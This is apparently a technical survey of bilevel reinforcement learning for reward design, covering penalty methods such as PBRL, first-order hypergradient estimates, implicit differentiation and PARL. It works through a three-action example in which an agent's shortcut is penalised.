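a landscape with one hill near $y=-1$, whose height grows with $x$, and another near $y=1$. The designer wants $x$ close to 2 and $y$ close to 1, and maximises $-(x-2)^2-(y-1)^2$. With the first-order condition as the constraint, the best point is $x\approx1.99$, $y\approx0.90$, with an outer value of about −0.01. But at that $x$ the hill near −1 is twice as high, so the agent goes to $y\approx-0.98$ and the designer gets −3.92. The true solution is $x=1$, where the hills are equally high and the agent, if it breaks the tie in the designer's favour, picks $y\approx0.96$. That is worth −1.00. The true solution does satisfy the first-order condition. The designer misses it because the false point looks better.

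A softmax policy behaves in the same way. Give the agent in the three-action example one adjustable number $\theta_a$ per action, a logit, with $\pi(a)=e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$ and no entropy bonus. The gradient of its return is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)\,\big(r_x(a)-J\big).$$

The factor $\pi(a)$ does the damage, because an action that the agent almost never takes contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however good it is. At $x=0$ the rewards are 1, 2 and 1.5. Consider a policy that takes the intended action with probability 0.99 and each of the others with probability 0.005:

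| Action | π(a) | Reward minus J | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 0.99 | −0.0075 | −0.0074 |
| Shortcut | 0.005 | 0.9925 | 0.0050 |
| Unpenalised variant | 0.005 | 0.4925 | 0.0025 |

The return is 1.0075 and the gradient has norm 0.009, which is small enough to count as converged under many stopping rules. The designer reads off an outer value of $0.99-0.005=0.985$. But the best available return is 2, so the inner gap is 0.99, and a competent agent would take the shortcut and give the designer 0. Even a less competent agent would leave the intended action after about a hundred gradient steps of size 1.

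A stricter tolerance doesn't help. If the two neglected actions have probability $\delta$ each, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ while the inner gap stays close to 1, so for any positive tolerance some policy with a large gap passes the test. Requiring a gradient of exactly zero doesn't work either, because a softmax policy with finite logits never reaches zero in this example, even as it approaches the true best response. A small gradient guarantees a small gap only under an extra assumption such as the PL condition, which says that the squared gradient norm is at least a positive constant times the gap.

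The outer search maximises $f$ over every policy that the constraint admits, so it leads the designer to whichever nearly stationary policy has the highest score. Here those policies are false best responses, since they score close to 1 and no real best response scores above 0. The same policy violates the tabular conditions. With $V=2$, the three actions lose the agent 1, 0 and 0.5, so the complementarity products add up to $0.99\times1+0.005\times0+0.005\times0.5=0.9925$, which is exactly the inner gap.

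## Replacing the agent by a penalty on its shortfall

A policy can have almost no gradient and still be far from optimal, like the softmax policy that takes the intended action 99% of the time. It is safer to constrain the inner gap itself. Write $J^*(x)=\max_{\pi'}J(x,\pi')$ for the best return available under the current reward. The designer's problem becomes

$$\max_{x,\,\pi}\; f(x,\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J^*(x)-J(x,\pi)\le 0.$$

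$J^*$ is the value function of the inner problem, so this is the value-function reformulation. It is exact for $J$ of any shape, because the gap is never negative and is zero only for a best response. However, the designer can evaluate $J^*$ only by training an agent.

The constraint is awkward to impose directly. Any policy that satisfies it sits at the minimum of the gap, where a smooth gap has zero slope. Solvers look for a point where the slope of the objective balances some multiple of the constraint's slope, and no multiple of zero balances anything. The usual way out is to allow a gap and charge for it:

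$$\max_{x,\,\pi}\; f(x,\pi)-\lambda\,\big[J^*(x)-J(x,\pi)\big].$$

The penalty constant $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of return that the agent forgoes worsens the designer's objective. If $\lambda$ is too low, the solution relies on a policy that suits the designer but that a return-maximizing agent would not follow.

### The price in the three-action example

When the agent is exact and has no entropy bonus, the penalised objective is linear in the policy, so apart from ties the agent takes a single action at the maximum. For each action, the table gives the best penalties $x$ and the resulting score.

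| Action assumed | Best x | Inner gap | Designer's value | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5λ |
| Shortcut | 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpenalised variant | 0.5 or more | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For $\lambda$ below 2, the solution has the agent taking the intended action, with a predicted value of 1 for the designer and a penalty of at least 0.5. But with any penalty above 0.5, the real agent takes the variant and the designer gets −1, the worst possible outcome. For $\lambda$ above 2, the solution is the true one, in which the agent takes the shortcut, the designer gets 0 and the penalty is at most 0.5.

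The threshold for $\lambda$ is the designer's gain from the false policy divided by the agent's loss from it, here $1/0.5 = 2$. If the variant gave a reward of 1.05 instead of 1.5, the agent would lose only 0.05 by taking the intended action, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 20. So $\lambda$ must be large when the agent is nearly indifferent, and the designer usually doesn't know beforehand how close to indifferent the agent is.

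A local search needs an even larger $\lambda$. At $x=2$ the intended action scores $1-0.5\lambda$ and the variant scores −1, so the search keeps the intended action until $\lambda$ reaches 4. When $\lambda$ is between 2 and 4, the global solution is correct, but a search that starts at $x=2$ still finds a designer's value of 1. When $\lambda$ is above 4, the search finds the correct value of −1 at $x=2$, but it stays there because the plateau is still flat.

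### How large the constant must be

Shen and colleagues generalise this. If $|f|\le C/2$ everywhere and $\lambda\ge C/\delta$, every global solution of the penalised problem has an inner gap of at most $\delta$. The proof compares the solution with the agent's best response to the same $x$. The best response has zero penalty, so the solution can be optimal only if its extra value to the designer is at least its penalty. That extra value is at most $C$ and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the gap, so the gap is at most $C/\lambda\le\delta$.

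The solution is also the designer's best choice among all pairs of rewards and policies whose gap is no larger than the solution's. This is weaker than solving the original problem, because a policy that is only slightly suboptimal for the agent can still change the designer's objective a lot.

For local solutions they need a property of the agent's problem called gradient dominance. If a table stores the policy's probabilities directly, then

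$$\max_{\pi'}\;\big\langle\nabla_\pi J(x,\pi),\,\pi'-\pi\big\rangle\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)\,\big[J^*(x)-J(x,\pi)\big].$$

Whenever there is a gap, moving towards some other policy raises the return at a rate proportional to the gap, so there are no bad local optima. (The printed lemma inverts the constant; the version here follows the proof.) The near-deterministic softmax policy is not a counterexample, because its small gradient was with respect to the logits. The derivative with respect to the probability of taking the shortcut is the shortcut's reward.

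Local solutions then have a gap of at most $\delta$ if

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\frac{L\,D}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)\;\delta},$$

where $L$ bounds how fast $f$ changes with the policy and $D$ is the largest distance between two policies. The paper's version leaves out the factor in front of $\delta$, which can be far from harmless: with 100 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.99$ it multiplies the required $\lambda$ by 10,000. In the three-action example the factor is 1 and $L$ and $D$ are both $\sqrt2$. The bound rules out a gap of 0.5 for any $\lambda$ above 4, which is exactly where the local search at $x=2$ gives up the intended action.

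The inner gap is what Shen and colleagues call the value penalty. They also propose a Bellman penalty, which requires an entropy bonus or a similar regulariser. With $Q$ and $V$ the best regularised returns, as before, it is

$$p_B(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[V(s)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big(Q(s,a)-\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The Bellman penalty is what the agent loses by following $\pi$ for one step from a random starting state and acting optimally afterwards. The value penalty adds up these one-step losses over the whole run, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. With the entropy bonus, the Bellman penalty equals $\tau$ times the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi$ to the softmax best response. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

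The Bellman penalty needs a $\lambda$ of order only $1/\sqrt\delta$, or more precisely $L/\sqrt{\tau\delta}$. Moving the policy a distance $d$ from the best response gains the designer at most $Ld$ and adds about $\lambda\tau d^2$ to the weighted penalty. The two balance at $d\approx L/(\lambda\tau)$, where the unweighted penalty $\tau d^2$ is about $L^2/(\lambda^2\tau)$, so multiplying $\lambda$ by 10 divides it by 100. For a gap of 0.0001 in the three-action example at $\tau=0.25$, this formula gives $\lambda\approx280$, compared with 20,000 for the value penalty. The two penalties coincide when there is only one decision, as in this example, so the smaller $\lambda$ comes entirely from the curvature that the entropy bonus adds.

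Because of that curvature, the gap does not fully close at any finite $\lambda$. A small deviation from the best response barely increases the gap, so the solution still deviates slightly in the designer's favour. The exact agent's gap has a corner at the best response instead of a curve, which is why a $\lambda$ just above 2 was enough to close it completely.

### An algorithm with two policies

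To search over $x$, the designer needs the gradient of $J^*(x)$. It looks as if this must involve the response Jacobian, because the best response shifts when $x$ does. But

$$\frac{dJ^*}{dx}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}+\Big(\frac{\partial\pi^*}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi},$$

and the last term is zero, because $\pi^*$ already maximises $J$ and small permitted changes to it have no first-order effect. This is the envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem. It works for $J^*$ and not for the hyper-objective because the agent optimises $J$ and not $f$.

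If the designer changes only the reward, the gradient of the value penalty is therefore

$$\nabla_x\big[J^*(x)-J(x,\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(x)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Both terms are averages over runs, so the designer can estimate them without a model of the environment. If several policies are best responses, the first term must be the same for all of them. This condition fails for the exact agent in the three-action example at $x=0.5$, where the term is −1 for the shortcut and 0 for the variant, and $J^*$ has a corner.

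Shen and colleagues build an algorithm called PBRL on this gradient. It keeps a proposed policy $\pi$, which stands for what the designer hopes the agent will do, and a reference policy $\hat\pi$, which stands for what the agent would really do. After choosing one of the two penalties, a step size $\alpha$, a constant $\lambda$ and a starting pair $(x,\pi)$, the designer repeats four steps:

1. Train $\hat\pi$ on the current reward until it is close to optimal.
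2. Estimate the gradient of the penalty, with $\hat\pi$ in place of the unknown best response.
3. Subtract $\lambda$ times this from the gradient of $f$.
4. Move $x$ and $\pi$ a distance proportional to $\alpha$ along the result, and project both back onto their permitted sets.

The update to $x$ raises the proposed policy's return relative to the reference policy's. The update to $\pi$ trades off the designer's value against the agent's return. In the three-action example, the penalty $x$ changes at the rate $\lambda\,[\hat\pi(\text{shortcut})-\pi(\text{shortcut})]$, so it rises when the trained agent takes the shortcut more often than the proposed policy does. When $\lambda$ is low, the proposed policy settles on the intended action while the trained agent takes the shortcut. The algorithm then raises the penalty until the shortcut no longer gives the agent the highest return, and the agent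 switches to the variant instead of the intended action.

With smooth objectives and a sufficiently accurate $\hat\pi$, the average squared gradient after $K$ rounds is proportional to $1/(\alpha K)$, plus the error from training $\hat\pi$. Since $\alpha$ has to shrink as $\lambda$ grows, the number of rounds needed to reach an average squared gradient of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\lambda/\epsilon$. Halving the permitted gap under the value penalty therefore doubles the number of rounds.

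### Three sets of experiments

The leader-follower tests of PBRL used ten randomly generated games, each with 100 states and five actions per player. Rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and those below 0.7 were set to zero to make rewards sparse. In the comparison method, each player followed the gradient of its own return, treating the other's policy as fixed. Both penalties gave the leader a higher return than this method did, with the value penalty giving the highest, and the follower's inner gap fell to zero.

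The penalty constants were small. The value penalty used $\lambda=2$, with one training step for $\hat\pi$ per round, and the Bellman penalty used $\lambda=7$, with ten steps. The method worked even though the general rule guarantees nothing at $\lambda=2$, where it permits a gap of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any follower could earn.

For preference learning, Shen and colleagues tested PBRL on the Atari games Seaquest, BeamRider and MsPacman. A program compared segments of 25 steps and preferred the one with the higher game score. Training began with 576 labelled pairs, and each round of reward learning added 16 more. The baseline was the 2017 method of Paul Christiano and colleagues, which fits a reward model and trains the agent on it but doesn't account for how the reward changes the segments that people will compare. On Seaquest the two methods reached similar final scores, though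 the baseline was less stable. On the other two games PBRL scored higher and came close to an agent trained on the true score. But PBRL was very sensitive to the weight on the designer's objective, which started at 0.001 (in effect, $\lambda=1000$) and fell during training. Shen and colleagues generally chose this weight by trial and error, watching whether the outer loss converged stably, rather than deriving it from the lemmas.

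Preference learning needs no penalty in the special case where each segment is a single action, future rewards are ignored, and the regulariser is the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The agent is then optimal exactly when $r_x(s,a)=\tau\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the state. Substituting this into the outer objective removes the reward and leaves the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of fine-tuning language models. The only difference is that DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the bilevel problem draws them from the current policy.

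The last set of experiments had two agents play a zero-sum game in the inner problem, with ten states and five actions per player. The designer could add up to 0.2 to the reward for any state and pair of actions. A best response is now a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the penalty is the sum of what each could gain by doing so. Over five random games with $\lambda=4$, PBRL brought the players close to equilibrium and gave the designer more reward than leaving the game unmodified or using a method that differentiates through one learning step of the players.

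### The hypergradient from two trained agents

PBRL moves $x$ and the proposed policy together. If the designer instead optimises the proposal fully for each $x$, the penalty method turns into a way of estimating the hypergradient. The proposal then solves

$$\pi_\lambda(x)=\arg\max_\pi\; J(x,\pi)+\tfrac1\lambda f(x,\pi),$$

which is the agent's own problem, tilted slightly towards the designer's objective. The envelope theorem gives the slope of the penalised objective:

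$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x,\pi_\lambda)+\lambda\Big[\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\pi_\lambda)-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\pi^*)\Big].$$

The designer trains one agent on the original reward and another on the tilted problem, takes the gradient of the return with respect to $x$ for both agents, and multiplies the difference by $\lambda$. The formula contains no second derivatives or response Jacobian.

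This recovers the agent's reaction to $x$, even though $x is held fixed for both agents, because mixed derivatives are symmetric. Let $W(x,t)=\max_\pi\,[J(x,\pi)+t f(x,\pi)]$, with $t=1/\lambda$. By the envelope theorem, $\partial W/\partial t$ at $t=0$ is the hyper-objective $f(x,\pi^*(x))$, so the hypergradient is the derivative of $W$ in $t$ and then $x$. If $W$ is smooth, the order doesn't matter, and the hypergradient is also the rate at which $\partial W/\partial x$ changes with $t$ at $t=0$. The estimate above is exactly the finite difference $[\partial_xW(x,t)-\partial_xW(x,0)]/t$, which approximates that rate.

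*A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Kwon, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) proved that the error of the estimate is at most a constant divided by $\lambda$, assuming that the inner objective, written as a loss, is strongly convex with curvature at least $\mu$. The constant grows as fast as $1/\mu^3$ when $\mu$ is small.

For the softmax agent in the three-action example at $x=0$ and $\tau=0.25$, the estimate is $\lambda\,[\pi^*(\text{shortcut})-\pi_\lambda(\text{shortcut})]$. The untilted agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.8668, and the exact slope is −0.352.

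| λ | P(shortcut), tilted agent | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4994 | +0.367 |
| 10 | 0.8944 | −0.276 |
| 100 | 0.8703 | −0.344 |
| 1,000 | 0.8672 | −0.351 |

At $\lambda=1$ even the sign is wrong, and a designer who followed it would raise the penalty. From $\lambda=10$ upwards, the error falls in proportion to $1/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the two probabilities also move closer together, so their difference becomes hard to measure. At $\lambda=100$ the difference is 0.0034, and a designer who estimated each probability from independent samples would need nearly two million samples of each to measure it to within 10%, compared with about 27,500 at $\lambda=10$.

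Kwon and colleagues' algorithm, F²SA, therefore starts with a modest $\lambda$ and gradually raises it. Each round updates the untilted solution, the tilted solution and $x$ in turn, with as little as one step of each. Raising $\lambda$ too slowly makes the bias last longer, while raising it too fast requires tiny steps in $x$. They tested F²SA on a problem outside reinforcement learning, finding weights for partly corrupted training data of handwritten digits, and it did better than methods that use second derivatives.

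### Letting the temperature fall

An agent's return is not strongly concave, so the theory of F²SA doesn't cover reinforcement learning directly. Zeng and colleagues adapt the method to an agent with an entropy bonus, then shrink the bonus toward zero so that the designer ends up solving the problem for the original agent.

Their method runs an ordinary agent and a tilted one side by side, each with its own policy, table of estimated returns and copy of the environment. In every iteration, each agent takes one action, and the designer moves $x$ along $\partial f/\partial x$ plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the reward gradients at the two state-action pairs just visited. Both policies and both tables also take one learning step, with the gradient of $f$, weighted by $1/\lambda$, added to the tilted agent's policy step. The designer can move $x$ without waiting for an inner training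 loop to finish. The steps in $x$ shrink faster than those of the policies, like $k^{-9/10}$ after $k$ iterations against $k^{-1/2}$, so that the agents can keep up with the changing reward.

The temperature falls like $k^{-1/20}$ and $\lambda$ grows like $k^{3/20}$, so after a million iterations the temperature has only halved and $\lambda$ has grown eightfold. Cutting the temperature to a tenth takes $10^{20}$ iterations. The guarantee is correspondingly weak, with the method needing on the order of $\epsilon^{-10}$ samples to find a point where the squared hypergradient is at most $\epsilon$. If the temperature stays fixed and the designer accepts the regularised problem, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of samples by about 1,000 with a falling temperature and by eight with a fixed one.

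Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where the designer places a goal and the agent loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from the goal. The designer wants the goal near the centre, but cares much more that the agent favours moving down and right. The best place for the goal is therefore the bottom right corner, and the method found it. Using only the direct gradient with respect to $x$, with the policy frozen, did not lead there, because that gradient reflects only the preference for a central goal. Fixed temperatures, whether large or small, gave worse solutions than a falling temperature. Training the agents at length before each change of $x$ also gave worse solutions, given the same number of samples.

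In their other test, they fine-tuned a small language model to write cheerful tweets. The language model and the reward model were four-layer transformers, and a rule-based sentiment analyser supplied the preferences in place of people. The method produced more positive text than standard RLHF, which fits the reward model once, to samples from the language model before fine-tuning, and then freezes it. The temperature was zero throughout, so this experiment did not test the falling temperature schedule, and the convergence proof does not apply to this experiment.

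### The condition behind the guarantees

These convergence proofs need the agent to keep up as $x$ moves. Each change in the reward opens a small inner gap, and the agent's next few learning steps have to close it at a dependable rate. The PL condition supplies that rate. For a policy with weights $\theta$, it requires some constant $c>0$ with

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J(x,\pi_\theta)\big\|^2\;\ge\;c\,\big[J^*(x)-J(x,\pi_\theta)\big]\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }\theta.$$

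If the return is smooth as well, every gradient step of a suitable size removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap. Any point where the gradient is zero must be optimal, and any point where it is small must be nearly optimal. This holds even if the return isn't concave or several policies are optimal.

Softmax policies without an entropy bonus fail this test, because their gradient can be nearly zero while the gap is still large. An entropy bonus helps as long as the probability of every action stays above some minimum. Zeng and colleagues rely on this to justify a PL constant that shrinks only in proportion to the temperature.

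That justification fails as the temperature approaches zero. Suppose the agent is at its softmax best response, except that the logit of an action with small probability $p$ is slightly off. The squared gradient is then at most about $4\tau p$ times the gap. If the action is strictly worse than the best one, $p$ vanishes exponentially as $\tau$ falls. In the three-action example with $x=3$, the shortcut has probability 0.00004 at $\tau=0.25$ and about $10^{-11}$ at $\tau=0.1$. No constant multiple of $\tau$ can stay below $4\tau p$ as $\tau$ falls, so the result for the original agent rests on an assumption that this simple agent violates. The proof also assumes that the matrix of second derivatives in the logits is always invertible. For a full softmax table the matrix is singular, because adding the same number to all the logits of a state doesn't change the policy.

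A more basic problem with neural-network policies is that the PL condition is not guaranteed, even when the action probabilities are smooth and positive and the agent can represent all values exactly. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) gives a counterexample that meets both conditions but has a suboptimal policy with zero gradient.

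This can happen in a version of the three-action example that leaves out the variant, sets $x=0$, and uses a single weight $\theta$ to control the policy through $\pi(\text{shortcut})=1/(1+e^{-h})$ with $h=\theta^3-3\theta-4$. For large $\theta$ the agent takes the shortcut almost always and earns nearly 2. But $h$ also has a local peak at $\theta=-1$, where the agent takes the shortcut 12% of the time and earns 1.12. Gradient ascent from any starting point below $\theta=1$ ends at this peak. An entropy bonus doesn't remove the flat point, because the policy doesn't change to first order at $\theta=-1$.

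In a penalty method, the reference policy can get stuck like this too. The measured gap of a proposal at $\theta=-1$ is then zero, although the true gap is 0.88, and the predicted value for the designer is 0.88. The designer gets that value only if the agent they finally train gets stuck in the same place.

Gaur and Aggarwal assumed a uniform PL condition in 2025. The 2026 paper instead derives the property it needs from the design of the network. The agent incurs a KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, and a large enough KL penalty makes the inner loss strongly convex within a ball around the initial weights. Gaur and colleagues prove that training stays inside the ball with high probability. They also reduce the noise in the tilted estimate by evaluating both agents on the same trajectories, suitably weighted, so that the random errors largely cancel as the tilt shrinks.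 This reduces the number of samples needed to about $\epsilon^{-2}$, with continuous states and a finite set of actions. However, the guarantee concerns the best policy within the ball, which may not be the best overall, and it requires the agent to stay close to where it started.

### Agents under constraints

Safety requirements often enter the agent's problem as constraints, so that the agent maximises its return subject to a limit on some other total, such as energy use or harm. For example, in preference learning the designer may fit one model of what people like and another of what they consider unsafe, and train the agent to maximise the first while keeping the second within a limit. Such constraints make the agent's response to $x$ even less regular, because several policies can be optimal, the multiplier on the limit may not be unique, and a small change in $x$ can make a limit start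 or stop binding.

Saxena and Aggarwal study this case. They don't need the PL condition because their outer objective scores the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns, averaged over its random runs, instead of an exact best response. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating a multiplier on the constraint. For the multiplier to stay bounded, every $x$ must allow some policy that satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin.

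The gradient comes from an unusual trick. Whenever training uses a reward $a$ that lies between $-A$ and $A$, the algorithm replaces it with a coin toss that pays $2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{a}{4A}$ and $-2A$ otherwise. With $A=2$, a reward of 1 becomes 4 with probability 5/8 and −4 with probability 3/8. The average is still 1, so learning is correct on average. But now $x$ influences training only through the odds of the coins. Once the outcomes are known, so is the final policy, and the designer can find the effect of $x$ by asking how it would have changed the probability of those outcomes:

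$$\nabla F=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_x f+(f-b)\sum_j\nabla_x\log P_x(\text{coin}_j)\Big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise. No derivative passes through the agent's learning steps, and the estimate is right on average even if the agent is poorly trained.

However, the sum runs over every reward and constraint signal used in training, so a longer training run makes the estimate noisier. The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples to bring both the agent's error and the designer's error down to $\epsilon$. The agent's error accounts for most of this requirement, since halving only that error takes 64 times as many samples.

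## Differentiating the agent's final policy

Implicit differentiation needs only the agent's final policy, whereas the coin-toss estimator of Saxena and Aggarwal tracks every reward used in training. Once training has converged, the gradient of the agent's return with respect to the policy's weights is zero. If the designer changes the reward slightly and the agent retrains, the gradient must be zero again, and this condition determines how much each weight changes.

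### The response Jacobian from a zero gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $J(x,\theta)$ the agent's return, including any entropy bonus. A converged policy $\theta^*(x)$ satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta J\big(x,\theta^*(x)\big)=0.$$

If this holds for every $x$ near the current one, the left side stays at zero as $x$ changes, so its total derivative is zero as well:

$$B+H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=0,\qquad B=\nabla^2_{\theta x}J,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J.$$

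The matrix $B$ records how a change in the reward disturbs the gradient while the policy stays fixed. The policy then has to move just enough to cancel the disturbance. Solving for that movement and inserting it in the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-H^{-1}B,\qquad \frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}-B^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f.$$

The implicit function theorem justifies the step. If the second derivatives are continuous and the Hessian $H$ is invertible, exactly one smooth branch of zero-gradient policies passes through the current policy, and its slope is $-H^{-1}B$.

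The softmax agent in the three-action example allows a check by hand. Take $\tau=0.25$ and $x=2$, and fix the variant's logit at zero, since only differences between logits matter. The best response then has the logit $(1-1.5)/\tau=-2$ for the intended action and $(0.5-x)/\tau=2-4x$ for the shortcut. So the response Jacobian must be $(0,-4)$. The matrices are

$$H=-\begin{pmatrix}0.026199&-0.000065\\-0.000065&0.000543\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.000259\\-0.002174\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla_\theta f=\begin{pmatrix}0.2093\\0.001656\end{pmatrix}.$$

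Multiplying $-H$ by $(0,-4)$ gives $B$, up to rounding. The slope of the hyper-objective is therefore $-4\times0.001656=-0.0066$, which correctly indicates that the designer should lower the penalty.

### One linear solve in place of an inverse

A policy with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, about four terabytes at ordinary precision. The designer never needs the inverse itself, only its product with one vector. With $A=-H$, which is positive definite at a well-behaved maximum, the calculation becomes

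$$A\,v=\nabla_\theta f,\qquad \frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+B^\top v .$$

One linear solve is enough for any number of reward parameters. Iterative solvers only need products of $A$ with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without building the matrix, by differentiating the inner product of the gradient with the vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. The method stores only the final weights and a handful of vectors of the same length, so its memory use doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

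The conjugate gradient method improves $v$ step by step, choosing each search direction so that it doesn't undo progress along the earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, it solves a problem with $d$ unknowns in at most $d$ steps, so two steps are enough for the example. With a large network, the designer stops long before $d$ steps, and the remaining error in $v$ tends to lie in directions where the return is nearly flat.

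The Neumann series is simpler. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, and the same expansion works for a matrix:

$$A^{-1}=\eta\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta A)^i,$$

provided that $\eta$ is positive and less than two divided by the largest curvature. Cutting the series after $n$ terms replaces the correct factor $1/c$ in a direction of curvature $c$ by $\big(1-(1-\eta c)^n\big)/c$. Steep directions come out right after a few terms. Flat ones come out far too small, although the agent's response may lie mostly there.

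That is the case in the example. At $x=2$ the agent hardly ever takes the shortcut, so its return barely depends on the shortcut's logit, and the curvature in that direction is about a fiftieth of the curvature in the other. Yet the shortcut's logit is the only one that responds to the penalty. With $\eta$ set to one over the largest curvature, the truncated series gives these slopes:

| Terms in the series | Estimated slope |
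|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0019 |
| 6 | +0.0011 |
| 14 | −0.0001 |
| 50 | −0.0036 |
| 200 | −0.0065 |
| Exact solution | −0.0066 |

With fewer than 14 terms, the sign is wrong, and the designer would raise a penalty that is already too high. The severity of the error depends on how the policy represents its probabilities. If all three logits are free, even a single term gives the right sign.

Solvers for large networks usually add damping by solving $(A+\beta I)v=\nabla_\theta f$ for some small $\beta$. This turns $1/c$ into $1/(c+\beta)$, which keeps $v$ from becoming very large along nearly flat directions but suppresses their contribution, much as truncation does. In the example, any $\beta$ above 0.0019, about 7% of the largest curvature, reverses the sign of the slope.

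Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, found conjugate gradient unreliable. On 100 small neural networks, its mean error was consistently outside the interquartile range, so a few of the solves must have failed badly. They instead used the Nyström method, which samples some columns of the Hessian at random and inverts the low-rank matrix they define. It worked with a damping of 50, whereas earlier work with conjugate gradient had used 500 on similar control tasks. But in their problem the policy takes the designer's place, and the inner problem is to fit the critic, a network that predicts returns. Fitting a critic is closer to ordinary regression than training a policy is, so the solver may well be less reliable in reward design.

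### The conditions in reinforcement learning

The formula assumes that the agent has converged, which a softmax policy without an entropy bonus never fully does. An entropy bonus, or a penalty on large weights, gives training a finite point to converge to. If the designer stops training before then, they compute $H$, $B$ and $\nabla_\theta f$ at slightly the wrong policy. The resulting error is roughly proportional to the remaining distance to that point, and the constant of proportionality grows as the smallest curvature shrinks.

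Uniqueness is more contentious, but the hypergradient can be defined without it. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* requires only that the optimum in use be isolated and have an invertible Hessian. If there are other optima, the hypergradient describes the branch that the agent is on. Shen and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they argue that implicit gradients are not well defined for reinforcement learning because the return is not concave and the agent may have no single best response to differentiate. However, the hypergradient can't show that a different branch is about to become better for the agent, or that an agent trained from scratch would end up on one.

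The Hessian of a neural-network policy is often singular, since many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, and the solution then depends on the damping or on where the solver starts. Even when an inverse exists, the designer has to estimate the matrix from trajectories, and inverting an unbiased estimate generally gives a biased result. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.02 and a small batch of trajectories gives 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but their inverses average 67 instead of 50. Averaging the inverses from more batches of the same size would not remove this bias.

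The other matrix, $B$, is easier. Each reward depends on the actions taken up to that moment, so

$$B^\top v=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_x r_x(s_t,a_t)\sum_{k\le t}v^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

This needs one pass along each trajectory and no second derivatives. The Hessian of the return generally has no such simple form, because changing the weights changes both the action probabilities and the states the agent reaches. Its usual estimator is very noisy because it multiplies whole-trajectory returns by products of such gradients.

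At the optimum there is a shortcut. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for an agent with an entropy bonus

$$H=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,g_t\,g_t^\top\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability of the action taken at time $t$. The expectation is the Fisher information matrix of the policy, a standard measure of how strongly its probabilities react to its weights. Estimates of it use only first derivatives and never have curvature of the wrong sign. The matrix in the three-action example is exactly of this form. But the identity requires that the agent has reached its optimum and that its network can represent the softmax best response. Away from that point, other terms appear in the Hessian and the Fisher matrix is only an approximation.

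In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer looks for a reward that makes the agent imitate an expert. For this problem, Sevriukov and colleagues solve a damped version of the linear system and clip the result before updating the reward. They compress the Fisher matrix into a sketch of $m$ vectors, which reduces storage from $d^2$ numbers to $md$. On CartPole and a linear control problem, the resulting policies were competitive, given the same computing budget, with a method that alternates single steps on the policy and the reward. For softmax policies, there are also formulas that don't use a Hessian, such as the one in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024).

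### PARL: preference data that depend on the policy

PARL (Souradip Chakraborty, Amrit Bedi and colleagues, August 2023; conference version 2024) applies implicit differentiation to preference learning, where the usual procedure does not account for how a new reward changes the segments that people compare next.

Let $\ell_x(d_0,d_1)$ be the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the person's label for a pair of segments. The hypergradient is

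$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x\ell_x(d_0,d_1)\big]+\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_x(d_0,d_1)\sum_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)\Big],$$

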